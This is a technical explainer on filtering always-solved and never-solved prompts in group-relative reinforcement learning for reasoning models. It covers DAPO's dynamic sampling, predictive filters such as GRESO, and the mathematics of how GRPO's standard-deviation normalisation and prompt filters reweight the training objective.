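# Filtering always-solved and never-solved prompts in group-relative reinforcement learning for reasoning

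## How group-relative training works and where prompts are filtered

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models to reason by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and making the successful attempts more likely. Group-relative methods, a widely used branch of this approach, have the model attempt each problem several times and score each attempt against the others. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many training systems therefore discard such problems.

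### Prompts, rollouts and pass rates

A prompt is the text of one problem. The model answers it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far, so two attempts at the same prompt usually differ. One complete answer, including the reasoning, is called a rollout, though some papers call it a trajectory or a response.

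A verifier automatically marks each rollout correct or incorrect. It usually compares final answers for mathematics and runs tests for code, and it may apply a parser for structured output (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The reward is usually 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. Because the verifier checks only the result, a rollout that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns full reward. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, count this among the weaknesses of rewarding outcomes alone.

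The pass rate of a prompt, p, is the probability that the current model solves it. Training systems can't observe p directly, so they estimate it with the sampled pass rate, the share of a small number of rollouts that the verifier marked correct. Papers often use the same name for both, but the two can differ considerably. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about a 43% chance of failing eight rollouts in a row, which gives a sampled pass rate of zero. Most filters use the sampled pass rate.

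### From rewards to updates

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, and the standard way to improve it is a policy-gradient update. Cui and colleagues write the direction of that update as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, A_t\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, y_t the token at position t, and π_θ the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the token more likely. The size of the advantage A_t affects how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

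In the simplest case the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, some estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout in question leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts reward and is typically about as large as the model in training. Zhihong Shao and colleagues removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

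$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much an update can increase the objective by changing any token's probability.

DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 outputs and scored them with a learned reward model. Such a model gives graded scores that will seldom tie exactly, so the rewards in a group should rarely all be identical. Ties are common, however, when a verifier can give only two possible scores.

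### A worked group of eight

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and the verifier marks two rollouts correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in any group sum to zero because the formula subtracts the group's mean reward.

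Rollouts with the rarer outcome each get more weight. When one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, while each of the seven failures has an advantage of −0.38.

If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1, every rollout's reward is also 1, and every numerator is zero. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and the numerators are again zero. The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so the formula would give 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. *AgentMath* (2025), a system that trains models to do mathematics with tools, includes such a constant in its version of the formula. With the constant added, every rollout's advantage is exactly zero, so all-correct and all-wrong groups have the same effect on the model.

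The original form of GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty does not depend on reward, so a uniform group (one whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect) can still change the parameters slightly. AgentMath and many other recent systems omit the penalty, so in those systems a uniform group contributes nothing.

The chance that a group is uniform depends on the prompt's pass rate p and the group size G. If the rollouts are independent, this chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G, the probability that all the rollouts succeed plus the probability that they all fail.

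| Pass rate p | Chance of a uniform group, G = 8 | Chance of a uniform group, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

"Always solved" and "never solved" are thus loose labels. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of its groups of eight responses will contain no correct answer, and a filter that drops uniform groups will drop the problem each time that happens. Doubling the group size makes this less frequent but also doubles the number of responses generated for every prompt.

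### Where a filter can act

A filter can remove prompts before training starts, just before the model samples rollouts, or after the verifier has scored the rollouts. Later filtering uses better information about the current model, but more computation has already been used by then.

The simplest approach is to screen prompts before training. Developers run a model over the whole dataset, estimate a pass rate for each prompt and remove the ones they judge too easy or too hard. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, sampled ten answers per prompt and used the resulting pass rate to remove trivial problems. This screening is done only once, but the estimates become outdated as the model trains. The model may come to always solve a problem it once solved half the time, or start solving one it had never solved. Some projects repeat the screening at intervals, but *Difficulty-Estimated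 Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the estimates still lag because the model changes continuously while the dataset changes only at each refresh.

A filter that acts just before sampling has to predict which prompts will give mixed groups, those with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, based their prediction on each prompt's own record. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they found that over 90% of the prompts with uniform groups in a given pass through the data had also produced a uniform group in some earlier pass. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with probability

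$$1 - p_e^{\,z}$$

where z is the number of uniform groups the prompt has produced in a row, counting back from the latest, and p_e is a base probability of trying it anyway. With p_e at 0.5, a prompt whose last three groups were uniform has an 87.5% chance of being skipped. GRESO never rules a prompt out for good, and there is a reason for that: about 20% of the prompts that had once given uniform groups later gave mixed ones. The method keeps separate values of p_e for easy and hard prompts and nudges them by one percentage point per iteration, aiming for a batch of samples in which about a quarter of the groups are uniform. Two thirds of that allowance goes to hard prompts, on the intuition that a stronger model gains more from retrying them.

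*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* filters prompts before generating any rollouts. It scores each candidate prompt with an estimator that is updated during training, and keeps only those with intermediate predicted success.

Filtering after sampling needs no prediction, because the rewards are already known, but it wastes the compute used on discarded rollouts. If a fraction u of groups is uniform, the system must generate an average of 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it keeps, or five groups when 80% are uniform. In a run on mathematics with tools reported in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), the filter removed 60.7% of the generated groups, so the system generated about two and a half groups for each one it used. GRESO reduces this waste but still discards any uniform groups that its prediction misses. On one dataset, Zheng and colleagues needed 6.3 million rollouts with GRESO, against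 13.1 million with filtering after sampling alone, for nearly the same average accuracy (57.5% and 57.8%).

### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

The best-known filter that acts after sampling is dynamic sampling. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, published it in March 2025 as one of four changes to GRPO, in an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They state it as a constraint on the training objective:

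$$0 < \text{number of correct rollouts in the group} < G$$

Both inequalities are strict, so a group of sixteen rollouts is kept if at least one is correct and at least one is incorrect.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the dataset.
2. Sample G rollouts for each prompt from the current model.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout, giving a reward of +1 or −1.
4. Discard the groups with no correct rollouts and the groups with G correct rollouts. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
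5. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the training batch needs, go back to the first step and draw more prompts.
6. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 does not change the advantages. In the group of eight above, the mean would become −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the two correct rollouts would still have an advantage of +1.73.

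Yu and colleagues used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a full batch of 8,192 rollouts, which they divided into 16 gradient updates. The model does not change while the buffer fills, so every group in the batch comes from the same version of the model. The number of mixed groups per batch stays constant, but the amount of sampling needed to find them varies.

A discarded prompt stays in the dataset and can return at a later step. *ReNCE* (2026) filters in the same repeated way but uses a different training objective. It describes the result as an implicit curriculum in which problems that are too hard drop out early in training and problems that have become too easy drop out later. ReNCE also permanently removes any prompt whose pass rate exceeds 0.8.

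Implementations need a rule for when mixed groups are scarce. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, the documentation for a training library, gives an example configuration that draws 1,536 prompts per round, three times the number it needs, and allows ten rounds. If the buffer is still short after ten rounds, which would happen if fewer than about one group in thirty were mixed, the run stops with an error. When a round produces more mixed groups than the batch can hold, the surplus goes unused.

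*ReToolSQL* (2026), a system that trains models to turn questions into database queries, avoids the loop by drawing twelve times as many candidate prompts as it needs in a single pass. It keeps mixed groups up to the batch size and leaves any unfilled places empty, so having too few mixed groups shrinks the effective batch but adds no waiting. It filters the groups before the trainer recomputes the token probabilities in each rollout, so the trainer skips this compute-intensive step for uniform groups.

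NeMo RL and ReToolSQL test whether the standard deviation of the rewards is above zero (or above a tiny threshold), while DAPO's constraint counts correct answers. The two tests give the same result when the reward depends only on whether the verifier marks an answer correct. Their results can differ when the reward has another component, such as a length penalty, because eight correct rollouts of different lengths may then have different rewards.

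### Why DAPO drops uniform groups

Yu and colleagues filter out always-solved and never-solved prompts because such prompts make each update smaller and noisier. An update averages over the groups in a batch, and a group whose rollouts all receive the same reward adds zero to that average, so fewer groups contribute to the update. Yu and colleagues also observed that the share of prompts with every rollout correct kept rising as the model improved, so batches of the same nominal size held fewer and fewer useful prompts.

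Zheng and colleagues found that late in their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only around 20% of prompts gave mixed groups. At that rate, about 100 prompts in a batch of 512 contribute to the update. The noise in an average falls roughly with the square root of the number of independent terms, so this update would be about 2.2 times as noisy, relative to its signal, as one from 512 mixed groups. Refilling the batch with mixed groups restores the full 512.

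DAPO begins its argument with prompts whose rollouts are all correct, and it reports a trend only for those prompts. Prompts with no correct rollouts also produce zero advantage because their rollouts all receive the same reward, and DAPO's filtering rule drops both kinds.

It is less clear whether refilling justifies the extra sampling. Yu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling did not much affect total training time, and that the run using it needed fewer steps. It was the last in a sequence of additions, and it raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. They also point out that when a system waits for all rollouts to finish, a few very long ones dominate the generation time, so extra prompts may add little. Zheng and colleagues found that rollout generation took 155.9 of the 178.0 hours in a run with dynamic sampling, and that GRESO cut the total to 88.3 hours. These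 findings are compatible, because dynamic sampling can be worthwhile compared with no filter and still waste much computation compared with a predictive filter.

### Earlier filters and curricula

Filters of this kind are older than DAPO, though only by a couple of months. The method of Cui and colleagues, PRIME, first appeared on 2 January 2025, and the project page for PRIME (2025) lists as its first step keeping only prompts on which the model's accuracy lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This looks like a stricter rule than DAPO's. In their main experiments, however, Cui and colleagues sampled four rollouts per prompt, and with four rollouts marked right or wrong the sampled pass rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. On mathematics problems, then, the band from 0.2 to 0.8 removed uniform groups and nothing else. (For code, PRIME's reward is the share of tests passed, so the band could cut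 differently.)

Cui and colleagues' reasons for filtering prompts in PRIME overlapped only partly with DAPO's. PRIME trains a second model alongside the first to supply rewards for individual tokens, and they meant the filter to balance that second model's data and keep problems at medium difficulty. They also reported that training was much less variable with the filter. Their published pseudocode filters each batch once and doesn't include the refilling step in DAPO's algorithm.

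Kimi k1.5 followed on 22 January 2025. Besides screening prompts before training, Kimi Team and colleagues used a curriculum that moved from easier to harder problems, and they sampled prompts in proportion to 1 minus the success rate. A problem with a success rate of 0.9 is therefore sampled a ninth as often as one with a success rate of 0.1, and a problem the model has never solved gets the highest weight. Dynamic sampling also moves training away from solved problems, but it leaves a never-solved problem out of the update until at least one rollout succeeds.

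### Two questions about the filter

The case for dynamic sampling rests on efficiency, and it leaves open what the filter does to the content of the lesson.

A model in group-relative training learns from the difference between its rewarded and unrewarded answers to the same problem. When a system filters out groups without this difference, does the model get a sharper contrast to learn from, or only more of the same contrast?

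The other question is whether filtering makes reward depend more closely on what the model does (psychologists call this dependence contingency), or only removes problems on which the dependence was impossible to see. Suppose the model sometimes checks its arithmetic before answering. On problems it always solves, it gets the reward whether or not it checks, and on problems it never solves, it gets no reward even if it checks. Filtering out both kinds leaves problems on which checking might decide the outcome, though it might equally make no difference.

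## Mathematical analysis of what a mixed group teaches

Training on a mixed group makes the model more likely to produce answers like the group's correct rollouts and less likely to produce answers like the incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick proved an exact formula for this update when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The formula separates the strength of each group's update from the number of groups that produce one, and filtering affects only the number.

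### The update from a single group

A rollout's score vector is the gradient, with respect to the model's parameters, of the log-probability the model assigns to the whole rollout. Moving the parameters along this vector makes the rollout more likely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, stress that the vector sums over every token, so a decisive reasoning step and the filler around it receive the same credit. The group's update is the average of the rollouts' score vectors, each weighted by its rollout's advantage.

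Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct. Write s̄₊ for the mean score vector of the correct rollouts and s̄₋ for that of the incorrect ones. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each incorrect one has −k/(Gσ). Averaged over the group, the k correct rollouts together put a weight of k(G − k)/(G²σ) on s̄₊, and the G − k incorrect ones put the same weight, with a minus sign, on s̄₋. Because k(G − k)/G² equals σ², this weight is simply σ, and the update is

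$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Subtracting the group mean puts a factor of σ² in front of the contrast. GRPO then divides by σ, which leaves the update multiplied by σ.

For groups of eight, the multiplier takes these values:

| Correct rollouts, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
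| Pairs of one correct and one incorrect rollout | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Multiplier in GRPO, σ | 0 | 0.331 | 0.433 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.433 | 0.331 | 0 |
| Multiplier without the division, σ² | 0 | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.109 | 0 |

The row of pairs explains why the multiplier peaks at an even split. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) classifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, a type of average taken over pairs of observations. Two rollouts with the same reward cancel out, so only the k(G − k) pairs with different rewards contribute, and an even split has the most of these. The peak is fairly flat, though, and a group with one correct rollout in eight still has about two-thirds of the maximum multiplier.

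For right-or-wrong rewards, with no clipping and no penalty for drifting from a reference model, the identity is exact only while the model is the one that sampled the rollouts. *DAPO* makes 16 gradient updates per batch, so the identity is exact for the first update and approximate for the other 15.

Some experimental evidence supports the picture of one main contrast per group. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, an NVIDIA model, on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight. They found that the separate contributions of the rollouts varied along only about two effective directions at every group size. A group of two can't have more than two, so only the results for the larger groups are informative. Larger groups still learned faster, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a better estimate of the direction from incorrect to correct.

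### Two meanings of a sharper contrast

A "sharper contrast" could mean that each group changes the model more, or that more of the groups in a batch change it at all.

The first factor, σ², depends on how evenly a group splits between correct and incorrect rollouts. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had already derived a bound on the squared length of the gradient that contains the same factor. The bound is largest when correct and incorrect rollouts are equal in number, and they used it to justify discarding surplus incorrect rollouts from hard prompts until the numbers are closer to equal.

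A longer update is better only if its noise does not grow as much. The squared advantages in any mixed group sum to G, so if correct and incorrect rollouts have similarly variable score vectors, the noise in the group's update is the same for every k and falls only as G grows. An even split is then more informative because its signal is stronger and its noise is the same. Trimming a group from one correct and seven incorrect rollouts to one of each raises the multiplier from 0.331 to 0.5, about 1.5 times, but doubles the noise, because the update now relies on one incorrect rollout instead of seven. The better argument for trimming is that it leaves the trainer fewer rollouts to process.

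Dynamic sampling checks whether a group's σ is zero. A group with nonzero σ passes and enters the update with the same rollouts, advantages and multiplier it would have had without the filter. For example, a group with one correct rollout in sixteen keeps its multiplier of 0.242, about half the maximum.

The filter raises the share of groups in the batch that are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect responses. This makes the average gradient less noisy and also larger, since zeros no longer dilute it. If 40% of groups are mixed, replacing the rest with mixed groups makes the average gradient about 2.5 times as large. The increase in size probably matters less than the reduction in noise, because *DAPO* trains with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This scaling largely cancels any lasting change in overall gradient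 size.

Filtering therefore gives each update more comparisons between right and wrong answers, but it does not make the comparison within any single group clearer.

### How often groups are mixed and what a kept group costs

A group is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, so it is mixed with probability

$$\Phi(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) interpret the probability of a mixed group as the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds minus the chance that all of them do. The formula gives the same value for success rates p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.1 below also applies to 0.9, and the row for 0.02 to 0.98.

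| Pass rate p | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Uniform groups, G = 16 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 8 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.02 | 85.1% | 72.4% | 53.6 | 57.9 |

The last two columns are G/Φ(p), the expected number of rollouts per mixed group if every prompt in the dataset had the pass rate shown. At a pass rate of 0.02, doubling the group size increases this number by only 8%. Most of the rollouts are needed to get one success, which takes 50 on average regardless of group size.

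Real datasets contain prompts of varying difficulty, so let Φ̄ be the average of Φ(p) over the prompts that the system draws. On average, a share 1 − Φ̄ of groups is uniform, so by the earlier rule, filtering after sampling requires generating m = 1/Φ̄ groups for each one kept. The rule follows from m = 1 + (1 − Φ̄)m, because the system always generates one group and, with probability 1 − Φ̄, has to start again with a new prompt.

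Filling a batch with B mixed groups takes about BG/Φ̄ rollouts. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The actual number is somewhat higher when a system draws prompts in large rounds and ends up with more mixed groups than it needs.

The expected number of groups generated for each one kept is the reciprocal of the average probability that a group is mixed. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have 0.02, with groups of eight, that average is 0.571, so the system generates 1.75 groups per kept group. Averaging the separate figures for the two kinds of prompt (1.01 and 6.70 groups) would give 3.85, more than twice the correct number. Dynamic sampling needs fewer groups than that because it moves on when a hard prompt fails to produce a mixed group. As a result, about 87% of the kept groups come from the easier half of the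 dataset.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, 1/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the share of prompts with no correct rollout. This formula accounts only for replacing all-wrong groups. Dynamic sampling also replaces all-correct groups, so the formula underestimates the sampling needed, and the underestimate grows as the model consistently solves more of its training prompts.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give a formula that looks quite different. They describe dynamic sampling as generating more responses to one prompt until the set contains both a success and a failure. The first rollout succeeds with probability p, after which the wait for a failure averages 1/(1 − p) rollouts. If the first rollout fails instead, the wait for a success averages 1/p. Adding the first rollout to the average wait gives the expected total:

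$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, 10.1 at 0.1 and 50.0 at 0.02. The algebra is correct, but *DAPO* uses a different procedure, discarding the uniform group and drawing new prompts.

Either procedure can need more rollouts than the other. Resampling one prompt stops at the first disagreement, so at a pass rate of 0.5 it needs 3 rollouts on average, while a full mixed group of eight needs 8.1. The resampled sets vary in size, and all the rollouts but the last have the same outcome. On a problem the model can never solve, however, resampling never stops, while dynamic sampling stops after G rollouts. Applying Xu and Ding's formula to dynamic sampling would therefore wrongly give an infinite number of rollouts for any dataset with even one unsolvable problem.

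Xu and Ding also note that, with either procedure, results with dynamic sampling usually count learning steps, while the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of that, for example five times as many. A plot of accuracy against learning steps therefore doesn't show the extra sampling.

### How dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts

Dynamic sampling keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which affects how much each kept prompt counts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this division gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never solved, because their rewards have a low standard deviation. They named this the question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but skips the division. As a separate change, it also stops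 dividing each rollout's contribution by its length. The bottom row of the table for groups of eight gives Dr. GRPO's multiplier.

Both multipliers peak at an even split, so it isn't obvious in what sense GRPO favors extreme prompts. The answer comes from comparing each update with ∇p, the gradient of the prompt's pass rate. The pass rate is the total probability of all correct rollouts, and from this it follows that the score vectors of correct rollouts average ∇p/p. The score vectors of all rollouts together average zero, so those of incorrect rollouts must average −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting gives the expected contrast:

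$$\mathbb{E}[\bar s_+ - \bar s_-] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is the same for every mixed group from a given prompt, whatever the value of k. In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by σ gives GRPO's expected update, and multiplying by σ² gives Dr. GRPO's:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \nabla p$$

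Dr. GRPO thus maximizes the average pass rate itself, while GRPO maximizes roughly the arcsine of its square root. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived GRPO's objective as one case of a general result that several popular training methods maximize some increasing function of the pass rate p. Basic policy-gradient training maximizes p itself, and fine-tuning only on the model's correct answers maximizes a function close to log p.

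Under Dr. GRPO, raising a prompt's pass rate by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the objective wherever the rate starts. Under the arcsine objective, going from 0 to 0.1 adds 3.2 times as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6. Going from 0.9 to 1 adds as much as going from 0 to 0.1, so nearly mastered prompts get extra weight as well as hard ones.

These figures assume very large groups. With eight rollouts the effect is much weaker, because hard prompts often produce uniform groups and so no update at all. The next table gives the weight on ∇p, calculated from the identity:

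| Pass rate p | Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, G = 8, per group sampled | GRPO, G = 8, per group kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 4.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.875 | 7.14 | 2.57 | 17.2 |

Per group sampled, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 gets 1.4 times the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 3.6 times under the large-group formula. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap between theory and practice. Using the pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 216,000 mathematics problems, they calculated that GRPO's division should raise the share of the total gradient on extreme prompts (pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9) from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the division raised that share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

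The last column of the table follows a formula from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged only over mixed groups and found that the weight on ∇p grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, which they present as a way group-relative training can become unstable. The large weights are less alarming than they look. A mixed group from a very hard prompt usually has one correct rollout, so its multiplier is the smallest of any mixed group. Its weight is large only relative to ∇p, which is often tiny on such prompts. Mixed groups are also rare on these prompts. At a pass rate of 0.02, about 15% of groups are mixed, and including the other 85% in the average brings the weight back to 2.57. This does not settle whether the overall objective changes when a filter replaces that 85% with groups from other prompts.

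Whether Dr. GRPO removes the difficulty bias depends on how a prompt's weight is measured. *DisCO* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because Dr. GRPO still weights the contrast between each prompt's correct and incorrect rollouts by p(1 − p). Measured against ∇p, however, the weight is the same for every prompt, because the expected contrast contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)) that cancels p(1 − p). If the aim is to raise average accuracy, ∇p is the more natural measure, and by that measure Dr. GRPO is unbiased.

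That does not make the arcsine objective a mistake. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) arrives at the same transform when analyzing training for success within several attempts, and describes it as a standard statistical tool for making the noise in an estimated proportion roughly equal at all values. It also notes that the transformed and original objectives have the same best solution, though training may reach it by a different path. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the plain pass rate, and they expect the best choice to depend on the task. They also show that increasing the small constant in GRPO's denominator brings GRPO's objective closer to the plain pass rate.

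In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. But GRPO's multiplier is at least twice Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group, so part of that gap may come from larger steps on all prompts. Each simulated prompt also had its own single parameter, so progress on one couldn't help or harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

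## Mathematical analysis of whether filtering changes what is optimized

Dropping uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, and refilling the batch with fresh random prompts makes GRPO's expected update larger but does not change its direction. On average, the model therefore still optimizes the same objective. This holds only if the filter drops nothing except uniform groups and those groups would have contributed nothing to the update. Many training systems break at least one of these conditions.

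### Why dropping uniform groups is neutral

A uniform group adds zero to the sum of updates, so removing it doesn't change the sum. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools more reliably, proves a version of this as a lemma: removing outputs with zero advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the trainer still divides by the original group size.

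Refilling the batch needs more care, because the system stops drawing prompts at a point that depends on the results so far. Okonkwo and colleagues handle this with Wald's identity, a theorem about sums with a random number of terms. Suppose the system draws prompts independently at random. Let ĝ_j be the update from the jth group, and let N be the number of groups the system generates before it has B mixed ones. N is a stopping time, which means that the decision to stop after a given group depends only on the groups up to that point. Wald's identity then gives

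$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g_j\Big] = \mathbb{E}[N]\;\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$$

where E[ĝ] is the average update from one random group, uniform groups included. On average N is B/Φ̄, where Φ̄ is the probability that a random group is mixed. Dividing both sides by B gives the expected update from a filtered batch:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{filtered update}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}{\bar\Phi}$$

A shorter calculation confirms the result. Each kept group is a random draw from the mixed groups, so its expected update is E[ĝ | mixed]. Uniform groups contribute zero, so E[ĝ] equals Φ̄ times E[ĝ | mixed], and dividing by Φ̄ gives the same formula.

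The filter increases the total weight of very hard prompts and easier prompts by the same factor, 1/Φ̄. The earlier dataset is split evenly between prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.02, with groups of eight. A kept group from a hard prompt has a weight of 17.2, compared with 1.87 for one from an easier prompt, but hard prompts supply only 13% of the kept groups. Multiplying weight by share gives 2.25 for the hard half of the dataset and 1.63 for the easier half. Without the filter, the figures are 1.29 and 0.93, so the filter raises both by a factor of 1.75.

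The proof assumes that the order in which groups enter the buffer does not depend on their content. A system that fills the buffer with whichever groups finish first breaks this assumption, because it favors prompts with short answers.

The result also applies only to the average direction of one update, not to the whole course of training. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, and longer steps early in the batch leave the model further from the version that sampled the rollouts. Clipping then affects more tokens, so runs with and without the filter can follow different paths even though they start in the same expected direction.

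### Filters that also drop mixed groups

A pass-rate band drops some mixed groups along with the uniform ones. Okonkwo and colleagues show that if a filter keeps a group with k correct rollouts with probability a(k), the group's multiplier σ effectively becomes a(k)σ. Dynamic sampling sets a(k) to 1 for every mixed group, so it leaves the multipliers unchanged. With groups of eight, a band from 0.2 to 0.8 sets a(k) to 0 when one or seven rollouts are correct. When a very hard or very easy prompt produces a mixed group, it is usually one of these.

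The next table gives the weight on the gradient of the pass rate, per group sampled, calculated from the formula in the previous section. Refilling the batch multiplies every number in a column by the same factor, so only comparisons within a column matter.

| Pass rate p | All mixed groups kept | Only groups with 2 to 6 correct kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
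| 0.02 or 0.98 | 2.57 | 0.23 |

The band reverses GRPO's heavier weighting of prompts with extreme pass rates, giving a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 about an eighth of the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. With groups of four, as in PRIME's mathematics training, the same band removes only uniform groups and so leaves the relative weights of prompts unchanged.

Removing a prompt for good also changes the objective, even when the reason for removing it is a uniform group. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drops uniform groups from each batch during training, which is neutral with respect to the reward. But the system also removes prompts permanently. Before training, it removes every prompt that the starting model always or never solved, and at each new stage it removes prompts that the model fully solved in the previous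 stage. Those prompts have zero weight from then on, including any that would later have produced mixed groups.

Choosing prompts by predicted pass rate has a similar effect, because a prompt's weight is proportional to how often the system draws it. When GRESO skips a prompt 87.5% of the time after three uniform groups in a row, the prompt keeps an eighth of its weight. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that every sampling rule defines its own objective. For example, if a rule concentrates on prompts near one pass rate, GRPO approximately maximizes a smoothed count of the prompts whose pass rate exceeds that level.

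A model that could solve every prompt would maximize all these objectives, as long as no prompt had zero weight. The weights matter because training ends before the model reaches that point and because improving on some prompts can worsen performance on others. The changed objective may also be a better one. For example, a developer might choose a band because they want the model to concentrate on problems it can nearly solve.

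### Correcting the bias with importance weights

Statisticians have a standard remedy for samples that over-represent some items, which is to give more weight to the under-represented ones. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, apply it to prompt selection in a method called DPPO. If the system prunes a prompt with probability P, it keeps the prompt a fraction 1 − P of the time. DPPO multiplies the prompt's update on those occasions by

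$$\frac{C}{1-P}$$

where C is the overall share of prompts kept. The factor 1/(1 − P) exactly offsets the prompt's rarer appearances. C is the same for every prompt and cancels the larger average that comes from dividing by fewer prompts.

DPPO ranks prompts by their mean absolute advantage when last sampled. For right-or-wrong rewards this mean is 2σ, so uniform groups rank at the bottom and lopsided groups just above them. The lower half are candidates for pruning. At the most aggressive setting, DPPO prunes each candidate with probability 0.9, so it keeps 55% of prompts. A candidate that is kept has a weight of 5.5, and a prompt from the upper half has a weight of 0.55. DPPO treats single rollouts the same way, pruning those with small advantages and giving extra weight to the ones that remain.

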